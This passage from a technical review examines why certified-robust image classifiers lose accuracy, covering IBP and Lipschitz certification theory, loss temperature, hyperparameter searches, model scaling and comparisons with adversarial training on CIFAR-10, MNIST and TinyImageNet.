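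The first result needs only three points, at −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, 1 and −1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so balls of any radius below 1 don't touch. Yet no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its depth or width, allows IBP to prove robustness at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so its output would be zero at both −1 and 1. By the paper's main theorem, when a network gives the same output at two such points, IBP's bounds include that output for some smaller interval strictly between them. Here that output is zero, so at some radius below 1 IBP cannot prove that the network is positive around 0.

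The theorem rules out a single network that IBP can certify at every radius up to the point where the balls touch, but not a network for a radius of 0.9, or even 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the usual radius of 0.031 is only about 30 per cent of the radius at which the balls around the closest training images from different classes would touch. The theorem therefore can't explain the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, although the paper presents it as an explanation.

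The second result does cover smaller radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are again 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at the points themselves. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP can't certify any such network on

⌈2/α⌉ + 5

or more points. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are too many. The cause is again lost cancellation. The score has to rise and fall between neighbouring points, and each turn needs more neurons. In a single layer, a ReLU that has become active stays active for every point further along in its direction. At one end of the row, many steep neurons therefore cancel to leave a moderate slope. IBP adds up their absolute slopes, so its interval keeps growing with the number of points until it contains zero.

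For any set of labelled points on a line, the same paper constructs a one-hidden-layer network that classifies them robustly at every radius up to the one at which the intervals around the points touch. The data in these examples therefore allow a robust network, and the obstacle is the proof method.

### Exact bounds from tighter relaxations

Tighter relaxations remove some of these limits. Baader and colleagues studied which continuous piecewise linear functions a ReLU network can represent with bounds that are exact on every box. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extended this work to relaxations that treat several neurons together. "Open" in the table means that the 2023 study did not resolve the case.

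| Relaxation | One input, rising or falling throughout | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Larger of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear bounds | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last column is surprising because a single ReLU can compute the larger of two inputs:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

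If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the upper edge of the triangle relaxation is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for this function avoids this kind of error under any relaxation that treats neurons one at a time, because every such network simplifies to the one above close enough to some point on the line x = y.

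A multi-neuron relaxation accounts for how x − y and y vary together, so it finds the exact maximum of 1. But it isn't exact for every network. In an example from the 2024 paper, the first layers map a square of inputs to a triangle with two thin arms. The point (1, 1) lies outside this shape but inside the convex region that the relaxation has to use. The next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every reachable point but 0 at (1, 1). The bound is therefore too low by at least 1, and scaling up the weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Relaxations that treat several layers together have the same problem if they cover only a fixed share of the network at a time.

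The same paper also proves a more encouraging theorem, that any piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly on a given region. The proof clips the network's output to the function's exact range on that region, which must be known beforehand. This clipping makes even IBP exact on one fixed region, so the theorem is weak evidence for training with multi-neuron bounds. The example with two inputs is better evidence because its multi-neuron bound is exact on every box.

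All these results concern exact bounds, but certifying a classifier doesn't require them. The lower bound on the correct class's lead only has to be positive, so a bound that is 0.5 too low still certifies the prediction if the worst-case lead is more than 0.5.

### Networks that intervals can certify

With a little slack, the answer to the existence question becomes positive, as Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) showed in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ above zero. If l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on a box, some ReLU network has IBP bounds that satisfy

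[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP bounds ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

A single network does this for every box in the region. If there is an accurate and robust classifier whose scores have a margin larger than δ, IBP can certify a network with the same predictions.

The construction cuts the height of f into thin slices and builds each slice from small bumps that equal 1 on a rectangle of inputs and drop to 0 just outside it. Clipping keeps each slice's interval between 0 and 1, so the looseness from a slice is at most its thickness. At most four slices contribute to the error on any box. The construction avoids the large terms of opposite sign that made the bounds loose in the earlier examples.

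The positive and negative theorems are compatible because the positive one allows a different network for each radius. In the three-point example, let f be 1 from −0.99 to 0.99 and −1 beyond ±1.01, with straight lines in between. With δ = 0.5, the theorem supplies a network that IBP can certify at a radius of 0.99. Another network works for 0.999, but no single network works for every radius below 1. The limit of ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points doesn't apply because these networks have more than one hidden layer.

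The theorem doesn't guarantee a network of practical size, though one may exist. The bumps sit on a grid that must be fine enough for f to change little from one grid point to the next. If 32 steps per colour value were enough, the grid for CIFAR-10 would have 32^3,072 cells.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the result to most common activation functions. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient general construction exists. If one could quickly turn any network into an equivalent one with accurate interval bounds, a single pass of IBP would give the original network's range of outputs, but even approximating that range is NP-hard. Even a robust network is therefore hard to convert in the worst case over all possible networks, though training on photographs may be easier.

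Baader and colleagues conclude that when certified training fails to match the best robust network, either the certified network was too small or the optimizer didn't find the right weights.

### Lipschitz bounds and straight pieces

A similar existence result holds for Lipschitz certificates. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a prediction cannot change within radius ε if its score exceeds every other score by more than (K₁ + K₂)ε, where K₁ and K₂ are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the two scores being compared. This check seems crude because each bound has to hold even where the score changes fastest in the whole input space.

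Leino (2023) proved in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that the check can still be exact if training can set the scores freely. With two classes, let the score be the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input changes this distance by at most the length of the move, so the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the size of the score is exactly the radius within which the prediction is safe. Mangal and colleagues conclude that accuracy, robustness and fast certification don't conflict in principle if inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart. They add that such a function may still be hard to learn, partly because tight Lipschitz bounds are hard to compute for deep networks.

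ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they can't represent this ideal score exactly. The points at a fixed ℓ2 distance from a corner of the decision boundary form an arc, but the points with a given score in a ReLU network form straight segments. Leino estimated the effect using a cube of side ε just outside a corner where d flat boundaries meet at right angles. If the network's level lines run parallel to the boundaries, the Lipschitz check certifies nothing in the cube, although only the part within ε of the corner is actually unsafe. That part fills 79 per cent of the cube in two dimensions and 0.25 per cent in ten. A larger network can approximate the arc with many short segments, so certification requires more capacity than a robust boundary alone. Leino suggests using smooth activation functions instead.

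1-Lipschitz networks can also fail to represent functions made of straight pieces. Many of these networks use the MaxMin activation, which sorts neurons in pairs. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, proved that such networks can't represent a zigzag that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −½ and ½, and then rises again. In their experiments, the networks seemed unable even to approximate it between −3 and 3. They designed an activation with two adjustable bends that lets networks represent every 1-Lipschitz function made of straight pieces with one input and one output. In certified image classification, though, they describe it only as competitive with MaxMin, so this particular gap in expressiveness probably reduces accuracy only slightly.

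They also wrote in 2023 that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seemed to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing from it. Their later 1-Lipschitz network fitted its CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, so the constraint doesn't always prevent a good fit. The earlier difficulty may have come partly from the loss function and the length of training.

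## The view that loss functions, tuning and model size cause the loss

A certified network can also lose accuracy because its designers chose a poor training loss, poor settings or too small a model. Better choices could then recover accuracy with existing certificates. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that keep the type of certificate fixed and change only the training or the model size.

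### Rescaling a network's scores

A common belief is that 1-Lipschitz networks are less accurate because the constraint limits the decision boundaries they can draw. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that it does not. Let g be any ordinary network and L its Lipschitz constant, which is finite but usually unknown. Dividing every score by L gives a new network:

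f(x) = g(x) / L

Dividing a network g by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network f. The division keeps the scores in the same order, so f and g predict the same class for every input. They therefore have the same accuracy, and each image is equally far from its nearest adversarial example in both networks. The Lipschitz constraint limits how steeply the scores rise on either side of the decision boundary, but not the shape of the boundary.

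This doesn't prove that designers can build f out of 1-Lipschitz layers. A theorem shows that they can for some architectures, but Béthune and colleagues knew of no such proof for the orthogonal layers they used, so they tested them. One network learned a boundary shaped like the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve. Another, with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, learned CIFAR-100 with randomly assigned labels. It reached 99.96 per cent accuracy on its training images and 1 per cent on new images, as expected with random labels. The constraint therefore allows extremely complicated boundaries, but these tests are weak evidence of how well such networks learn from real labels.

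The bigger problem is that rescaling does not increase the certified radii. Suppose an ordinary network has a Lipschitz constant of 10,000 and the winning class leads by 10. Dividing the outputs by 10,000 reduces the constant to 1 and the lead to 0.001. The certified radius is then 0.001/√2, or about 0.0007, which is 200 times smaller than 36/255. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) use a formula to show that rescaling a trained network changes the lead and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so every certified radius stays the same. The rescaling argument proves that a 1-Lipschitz network can be as accurate as an ordinary one, but not that it can also have useful radii.

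The experiment with random labels offers some evidence on radii too. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, the network had a certified accuracy of 38.2 per cent on its training images at 36/255. Béthune and colleagues also trained it with a margin loss, which for two classes is

loss = −y·f(x) + α · max(0, m − y·f(x))

where y is the label, 1 or −1. The second term penalizes an image until its score is on the correct side of the boundary by at least the margin m. Training accuracy was almost the same, at 99.8 per cent, but certified accuracy on the training images rose to 91 per cent. The choice of loss can thus matter a great deal for certificates even when it hardly affects accuracy. On test images, certified accuracy was zero with both losses.

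### The temperature of the loss

Cross-entropy has a hidden setting that Béthune and colleagues blame for part of the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. With two classes, the loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−τ·y·f(x)))

The temperature τ multiplies the scores f, and common software sets it to 1. (Many papers divide by the temperature instead, so their high values correspond to low ones here.) The loss depends only on the product of τ and f, so doubling τ has the same effect as doubling the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant.

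An ordinary network can make up for a low τ by enlarging its weights. Béthune and colleagues proved that its Lipschitz constant grows without limit if training drives its cross-entropy towards zero. A 1-Lipschitz network can't compensate this way, so its scores stay small. Suppose one image has a score of 0.2 on the right side of the boundary and another has a score of 0.2 on the wrong side. At τ = 1, the loss gradients for the two scores have relative sizes of 0.45 and 0.55, so training pushes the correctly classified image further from the boundary almost as strongly as it corrects the misclassified one. At τ = 32, the relative sizes are 0.002 and 0.998, so training acts almost entirely on the misclassified image.

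When τ is close to zero, training maximizes the average of y·f(x), which counts scores on the right side of the boundary as positive and scores on the wrong side as negative. This can reduce accuracy even when the classes don't overlap. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line. The positive class has 60 per cent of its examples at 0 and 40 per cent at 2, and the negative class has 40 per cent at 1 and 60 per cent at 3. A zigzag function that scores these four points, from left to right, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 classifies everything correctly, with an average of 0.5. The straight line f(x) = 0.5 − x has a higher average of 0.7 but misclassifies the positive examples at 2, which are a fifth of the data. Béthune and colleagues proved that in the worst case the error can come arbitrarily close to 50 per cent.

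They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a small network of 1.6 million parameters, trained without data augmentation. The radii in the table are ℓ2 radii, and the attack is PGD at 36/255.

| Temperature τ | Clean | Under attack, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 39.5 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
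| 1 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 53.5 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 52.5 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

At a radius of 36/255, the default temperature of τ = 1 is a poor choice, because raising τ to 2 adds 5.9 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of certified accuracy. Beyond 2 there is a trade-off, since τ = 4 adds another 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy by 1.7. The best temperature for certified accuracy is lower at larger radii. It also depends on the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, all distances are 255 times larger, and the same τ acts like one 255 times higher.

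High temperatures also make the certificates less complete. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grows from 2.5 points at τ = 0.25 to almost 22 points at τ = 8. Some of the uncertified images are probably robust.

With a well-chosen temperature or margin, an even smaller network of 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, only about 3 points below a standard CNN7. Béthune and colleagues trained it with data augmentation but without batch normalization, dropout or residual connections, which are standard aids to accuracy. But among their networks on the Pareto front, higher clean accuracy came with lower certified accuracy, so clean accuracy alone doesn't show how accurate a network can be while certifying useful radii.

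Chiron and colleagues give both figures for a larger network, a version of ResNet-18. They fixed the temperature and varied the Lipschitz constant L instead, which is equivalent. They ran AutoAttack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, about 3.5 times as large as 36/255.

| Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Under AutoAttack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
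| L = 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| Standard | 93.0 | – | 0.3 |

The network with L = 128 confirms the objection to the rescaling argument, because it has 88.6 per cent clean accuracy but almost no certificates at 36/255. The table also supports Béthune and colleagues, since raising L from 1 to 4 adds 15 points of clean accuracy and 6 points of certified accuracy. A comparison that used only the L = 1 network would put the accuracy loss at 30 points, half of which was avoidable. About 15 points of loss remain at L = 4, which has the highest certified accuracy in the table.

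Chiron and colleagues propose LiST, a method that chooses L automatically by calibrating the network. A network is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. After each pass through the training data, LiST uses held-out images to find the number T by which to divide the scores so that confidence matches accuracy. It then divides L by T, so an overconfident network gets a tighter constraint. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

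Calibration favours clean accuracy. The calibrated network reached 86.6 per cent clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 34.5 per cent in the main comparison and only 25.8 per cent in a separate test. To raise certified accuracy, Chiron and colleagues subtracted an offset of 3 from the correct class's score during training, which forces the network to score that class above the others by a wider margin. This gave 76.9 per cent clean and 63.1 per cent certified accuracy, close to the results for the network with L = 4. LiST therefore makes a good compromise easier to find, but clean accuracy must still be traded against certified accuracy.

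### A systematic search of the settings

Networks trained with interval bounds have many more settings, and researchers have usually reported results for only one combination of settings per method. Some tuned for certified accuracy alone, others tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, and most papers don't explain how they tuned. A new method can therefore look better only because its developers tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance between clean and certified accuracy.

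Kaulen and colleagues compared whole Pareto fronts instead. They studied four main methods, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, all with the CNN7 network. For each method and benchmark, they ran 300 trials in three searches of 100. Each search fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to pick the next settings to try, favouring those most likely to extend the front. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the searches used quick, incomplete verifiers. Afterwards, they ran α,β-CROWN on representative networks from each front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

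The table compares some of the CIFAR-10 networks they found with earlier results from CTBENCH, by Mao and colleagues, which also tuned each method systematically. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| ℓ∞ radius | Method | CTBENCH | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
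| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |

CROWN-IBP gained the most at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues report that its clean accuracy improved by nearly 6 points over the best earlier results. The network they list has 5.3 points more clean accuracy and 5.9 points more certified accuracy than the original 2020 network. Part of the certified gain may come from the verifier, because the 2020 figure relied on an incomplete one, but a verifier can't change clean accuracy. The software doesn't explain the gain in clean accuracy either, because when they retrained CROWN-IBP in their own code with settings from a 2021 paper, clean accuracy was only 67.3 per cent.

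SABR improved even more on TinyImageNet, from 30.6 to 42.1 per cent clean accuracy and from 21.0 to 27.4 per cent certified accuracy. Poor tuning therefore caused much of the accuracy loss reported for these two methods. The best methods at 2/255 improved by only a point or two. SABR had higher clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP had slightly higher certified accuracy.

At 8/255, some networks gained a few points of clean accuracy, but certified accuracy stayed close to 35 per cent for every method. All four methods contributed to the combined front, including plain IBP from 2018. The highest clean accuracy in the table at this radius, 56.1 per cent, is still 35 points below that of a standard CNN7. If better settings could close most of that gap, 300 trials for each of the four methods should have closed at least part of it. Methods based on IBP probably have a more basic limit at this radius.

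### The settings that mattered most

For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the most important setting was the weight κ on ordinary training:

training loss = κ · (loss on unaltered images) + (1 − κ) · (loss from the bounds)

The original IBP method lowered κ from 1 to 0 as the perturbation radius grew during training. Later researchers dropped this gradual change as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that it was needed for the best results, often with higher values of κ and longer initial phases than earlier papers had used. The higher values fit the evidence on over-regularization, since raising κ reduces the influence of the loose bounds.

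The corresponding settings for the newer methods were the size of SABR's small box and the weight α on MTL-IBP's bound. The strength of the attack used in training also mattered, as did the training radius, which can differ from the evaluation radius. Good values varied between benchmarks. For example, SABR did better when the radius increased more slowly on CIFAR-10 and faster on TinyImageNet.

Changing one setting at a time can miss such combinations. Kaulen and colleagues also kept the published settings for MTL-IBP and varied only α, over 20 values. Their full search started without the published settings, but it matched the front found by varying α alone and beat parts of it at 2/255.

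### How much tuning on the test set inflates the results

When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on validation images, accuracy dropped at 8/255 as it had at 2/255, and the 8/255 fronts were worse almost everywhere. A search with hundreds of trials favours networks that happen to suit the images used for tuning, and they conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. The validation images were a fifth of the training set, so training on less data may also have lowered the results somewhat.

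Random variation adds to the problem because the search tried each combination of settings only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected networks from three random starting points, some were worse than others on both clean and certified accuracy, so they had reached the front by luck. Gains of one or two points could therefore be partly an artefact of the search. But random variation of about half a point cannot explain the gains of 9 points for CROWN-IBP and 11 for SABR.

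### Width and depth

For networks trained with interval bounds, a larger model brings modest gains. In a preliminary test at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues found that a wider CNN7 gave very good results overall, but standard CNN7 networks still made up more than half of SABR's front. They gave the verifier only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

Size matters more for 1-Lipschitz networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained LipNeXt models of different depths and widths (channels per layer) on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Depth is fixed in the first five rows of the table, and width is fixed at 2,048 in the next four.

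| Depth | Width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 32 | 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 32 | 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

Each increase in width roughly doubles the number of parameters, from 64 million up to one billion. On average, a doubling adds 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Since both rise together, the wider networks aren't giving up certified accuracy to gain clean accuracy, and the smaller networks were too small for this task.

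Added depth helps less. Going from 8 to 16 layers adds almost 13 points of clean accuracy, but going from 32 to 128 adds less than 2. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson held the size at one billion parameters, 32 layers worked best, and clean accuracy was about 2 points lower with 8 layers. In that comparison, the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 has 50.1 per cent clean and 28.9 per cent certified accuracy, but in the table it has 47.5 and 26.8 per cent. The difference is about as large as the gain from one step in width. If the higher figures are right, the gains from depth don't level off so clearly.

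Some design choices greatly affect accuracy at a fixed model size. LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its channels sideways or up and down. On CIFAR-10, shifting a quarter of the channels gave 85.0 per cent clean and 73.2 per cent certified accuracy, while shifting all of them gave 79.0 and 67.4 per cent. Both versions preserve distances equally well, so the strength of the constraint does not explain the drop of about six points in each measure.

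The scaling runs can't show how much of the accuracy gap comes from model size, because they include no standard networks trained on the same 400 classes. Standard networks also improve with size, so the gap may shrink more slowly than LipNeXt's accuracy rises. A shortage of parameters for ordinary classification can't fully explain the gap, since the far smaller ResNet-50 is much more accurate on all 1,000 classes. Certified networks seem to need far more parameters for the same accuracy, which fits Leino's argument that certification takes more capacity than a robust boundary alone.

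It is also unclear how long accuracy will keep rising with model size. On the full ImageNet dataset, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised clean accuracy at a radius of 1 from 40.2 to 41.0 per cent and certified accuracy from 21.1 to 22.4 per cent. At a radius of 36/255, clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points and certified accuracy by 0.9. These gains are smaller than the average gains on 400 classes. At this rate, increasing model size alone would not bring LipNeXt close to a standard network's accuracy at any practical scale.

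## How much of the loss comes from robustness and how much from certification

Better settings and larger models recover some of the clean accuracy that certified networks lose. Comparing certified networks with each other can't explain the rest of the loss, so researchers also need an adversarially trained network, which resists attacks but has no proof of robustness. The four explanations imply different accuracies for this network. If the data or a shortage of examples causes the loss, it should lose about as much clean accuracy as a certified network, since both are trained for robustness at the same radius. If loose bounds are the cause, most of the loss should appear only when training uses the bounds. Poor settings or a small model could reduce either network's accuracy.

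A fair test compares a standard, an adversarially trained and a certified network with the same architecture, training images, radius and norm, and with similar training time and tuning. Strong adversarial training is especially important. If it is weak, the network stays accurate without becoming very robust, and the accuracy gap between it and the certified network then includes loss that robustness would cause even without certification.

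### Adversarial training against four convex relaxations

De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with four kinds of certified training: IBP, Fast-IBP (the 2021 version with shorter training), CROWN-IBP and COAP, the 2018 method of Wong and Kolter, which has the tightest bounds of the four. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii were 0.1 and 0.75 on MNIST, 2/255 and 36/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 and 5/255 on TinyImageNet. They used a different architecture for each dataset and measured robustness to attack with AutoAttack. COAP was too computationally demanding to run on TinyImageNet.

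The best certified network's clean accuracy was up to 2 points lower than the adversarially trained network's on MNIST, up to 25 points lower on CIFAR-10 and up to 35 points lower on TinyImageNet. It was usually also less robust, with accuracy under attack up to 15 points lower on CIFAR-10 and up to 20 points lower on TinyImageNet.

The gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew with the ℓ∞ radius, from about 17 percentage points at 2/255 to 26 at 4/255 and 30 at 8/255. At 8/255, though, Fast-IBP had slightly higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training (32.5 per cent compared with 30.2).

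MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm was the main exception. Fast-IBP resisted attacks better than adversarial training at all four radii tested. At a radius of 0.4, its accuracy under attack was 89.6 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower. Part of that lead may be due to a weak adversarial training baseline. At a radius of 0.3, the adversarially trained network reached 90.5 per cent under attack, whereas Mao and colleagues reached 95.0 per cent with a stronger form of adversarial training called EDAC, slightly more than with any of their certified networks.

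De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, make the same criticism of the whole comparison, pointing out that training schedules and optimizers differed between methods. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training made 150 passes through the data, while IBP and CROWN-IBP made 2,000. They reached 37.8 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 with an adversarial method that takes only one attack step, although on a different network. A stronger baseline would probably have erased Fast-IBP's lead at that radius.

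The 25-point gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the ℓ2 test and reflects the choice of method more than certification in general. At a radius of 36/255, COAP's clean accuracy was about 60 per cent, while the ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained with a Lipschitz constant of 4 reached 78.2 per cent and was certified without convex relaxation.

### What widens the gap

De Bartolomeis and colleagues then looked for the conditions under which certified training does worst. They used COAP to train networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The 500 training points came from an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres in 10 dimensions, with one class on each sphere.

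In the main version, the radii of the spheres differ by 20, so a boundary halfway between them is 10 away from every point. A classifier that uses this boundary, checking only a point's distance from the centre, is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than 10, so robustness to such perturbations doesn't require any loss of accuracy on this data.

One experiment limited the attacker to a few random directions at right angles to each other. The more directions there are, the more likely one is to point almost directly at the decision boundary. A simple search along each direction finds the worst perturbation exactly, so weak attacks can't distort the result. At a radius of 5 on the spheres, the gap between COAP and adversarial training grew to 25 points of clean accuracy and 45 points of robust accuracy as the number of directions rose. On CIFAR-10, it grew to 15 points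 of clean accuracy and 5 points of robust accuracy.

A larger radius also widened the gap on both datasets. Moving the spheres closer together widened it too, producing gaps of up to 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 points in accuracy under attack at a fixed radius of 4. This test can't be repeated on the photographs in CIFAR-10, because the distance between their classes is fixed.

Both methods used the same 500 training points, so a shortage of data alone can't explain why COAP did so much worse. The network's small size may have contributed, since certifiable robustness can require more neurons than robustness does.

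### Unstable neurons

De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that these conditions all act through unstable neurons. A ReLU neuron is unstable at an image if the bounds on its input include both positive and negative values. These are the undecided neurons that a complete verifier has to split into two cases.

Convex relaxations are exact for stable neurons. If a neuron's input lies between 1 and 3, for example, its output always equals its input, so a straight line describes it perfectly. For an unstable neuron, the relaxation also allows outputs that the neuron can't produce, and many such errors together over-regularize the network.

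When classes are close together relative to the radius, the decision boundary has to bend more tightly around the data. A ReLU network makes a bend by switching neurons on or off, so more neurons switch near the training points. De Bartolomeis and colleagues counted unstable neurons throughout training and found more of them when the radius was larger, the classes were closer together, or the attacker could perturb the input in more directions.

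This is only a correlation. As they acknowledge, no experiment can change the number of unstable neurons without changing something else in the network.

Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons in trained networks by adding random noise to an image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched between active and inactive. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC did. Certified training therefore seems to remove unstable neurons, which make bounds loose.

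One way to stabilize a neuron is to switch it off for every input, but then it contributes nothing to the prediction. Mao and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 kept more neurons active at the larger radius, but certified networks did not. This could explain some of the lost accuracy at 8/255. However, inactive neurons don't always reduce accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.1, networks trained with MTL-IBP had more inactive neurons than those trained with plain IBP and were still more accurate.

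### Matched results for newer methods

Mao and colleagues also come closest to a fair comparison of standard, adversarial and certified training. They trained CNN7 networks all three ways in one software library and tuned them systematically. Adversarial training used PGD, and certified training used MTL-IBP. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and the accuracy lost to robustness and to certification in percentage points.

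| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Standard | Adversarial | Certified | Robustness cost | Certification cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 99.18 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 98.74 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 78.82 | 2.60 | 9.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 54.28 | 12.56 | 24.43 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 35.97 | 1.18 | 10.81 |

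Certification accounts for most of the loss in every row, from about two thirds at 8/255 to about nine tenths on MNIST and TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, the loss is 12 points against the matched baseline, compared with 46 against the pre-trained one.

As in the worked example at 2/255, the extra loss at 8/255 doesn't bring more resistance to attack. EDAC had 78.95 per cent clean accuracy and 42.48 per cent under attack, while the certified network, MTL-IBP, had 54.28 and 36.02. MTL-IBP's only advantage was its proof of robustness.

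Mao and colleagues tuned the certified networks mainly for certified accuracy, which may slightly inflate the loss from certification. Kaulen and colleagues' retuned SABR network reached 56.06 per cent clean accuracy at 8/255 by giving up about a point of certified accuracy. With that network, the loss from certification is 22.7 points instead of 24.4.

For a more direct test, Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term from AD-CERT on CIFAR-10, so the student was trained only to imitate the adversarially trained teacher. Both networks used the CNN7 architecture.

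| ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Imitation only | 88.64 | 73.62 |
| 2/255 | Imitation and IBP | 79.21 | 68.39 |
| 8/255 | Imitation only | 77.08 | 41.64 |
| 8/255 | Imitation and IBP | 53.69 | 36.69 |

Adding the IBP term lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points at the smaller radius and 23.4 at the larger one, almost matching the losses from certification in the previous table. The test at 8/255 is imperfect because the two students may have had different teachers. Melis and colleagues list the teacher's clean accuracy as 78.95 per cent in this experiment and 73.55 per cent in their main comparison.

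One experiment on TinyImageNet varied the weight of the interval bound propagation (IBP) term over a hundredfold range. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but it dropped sharply once the weight was too low for the verifier to prove much.

### Very large radii

Certified training can produce a more robust network than adversarial training when the radius is large enough. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 networks for 160 epochs, some with plain IBP and others with adversarial training that used ten attack steps. The table gives averages over five runs, with certificates computed by IBP alone, without a complete verifier.

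| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, under attack | IBP, clean | IBP, under attack | IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 77.1 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 58.4 | 21.1 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 40.0 | 15.1 | 23.5 | 16.7 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

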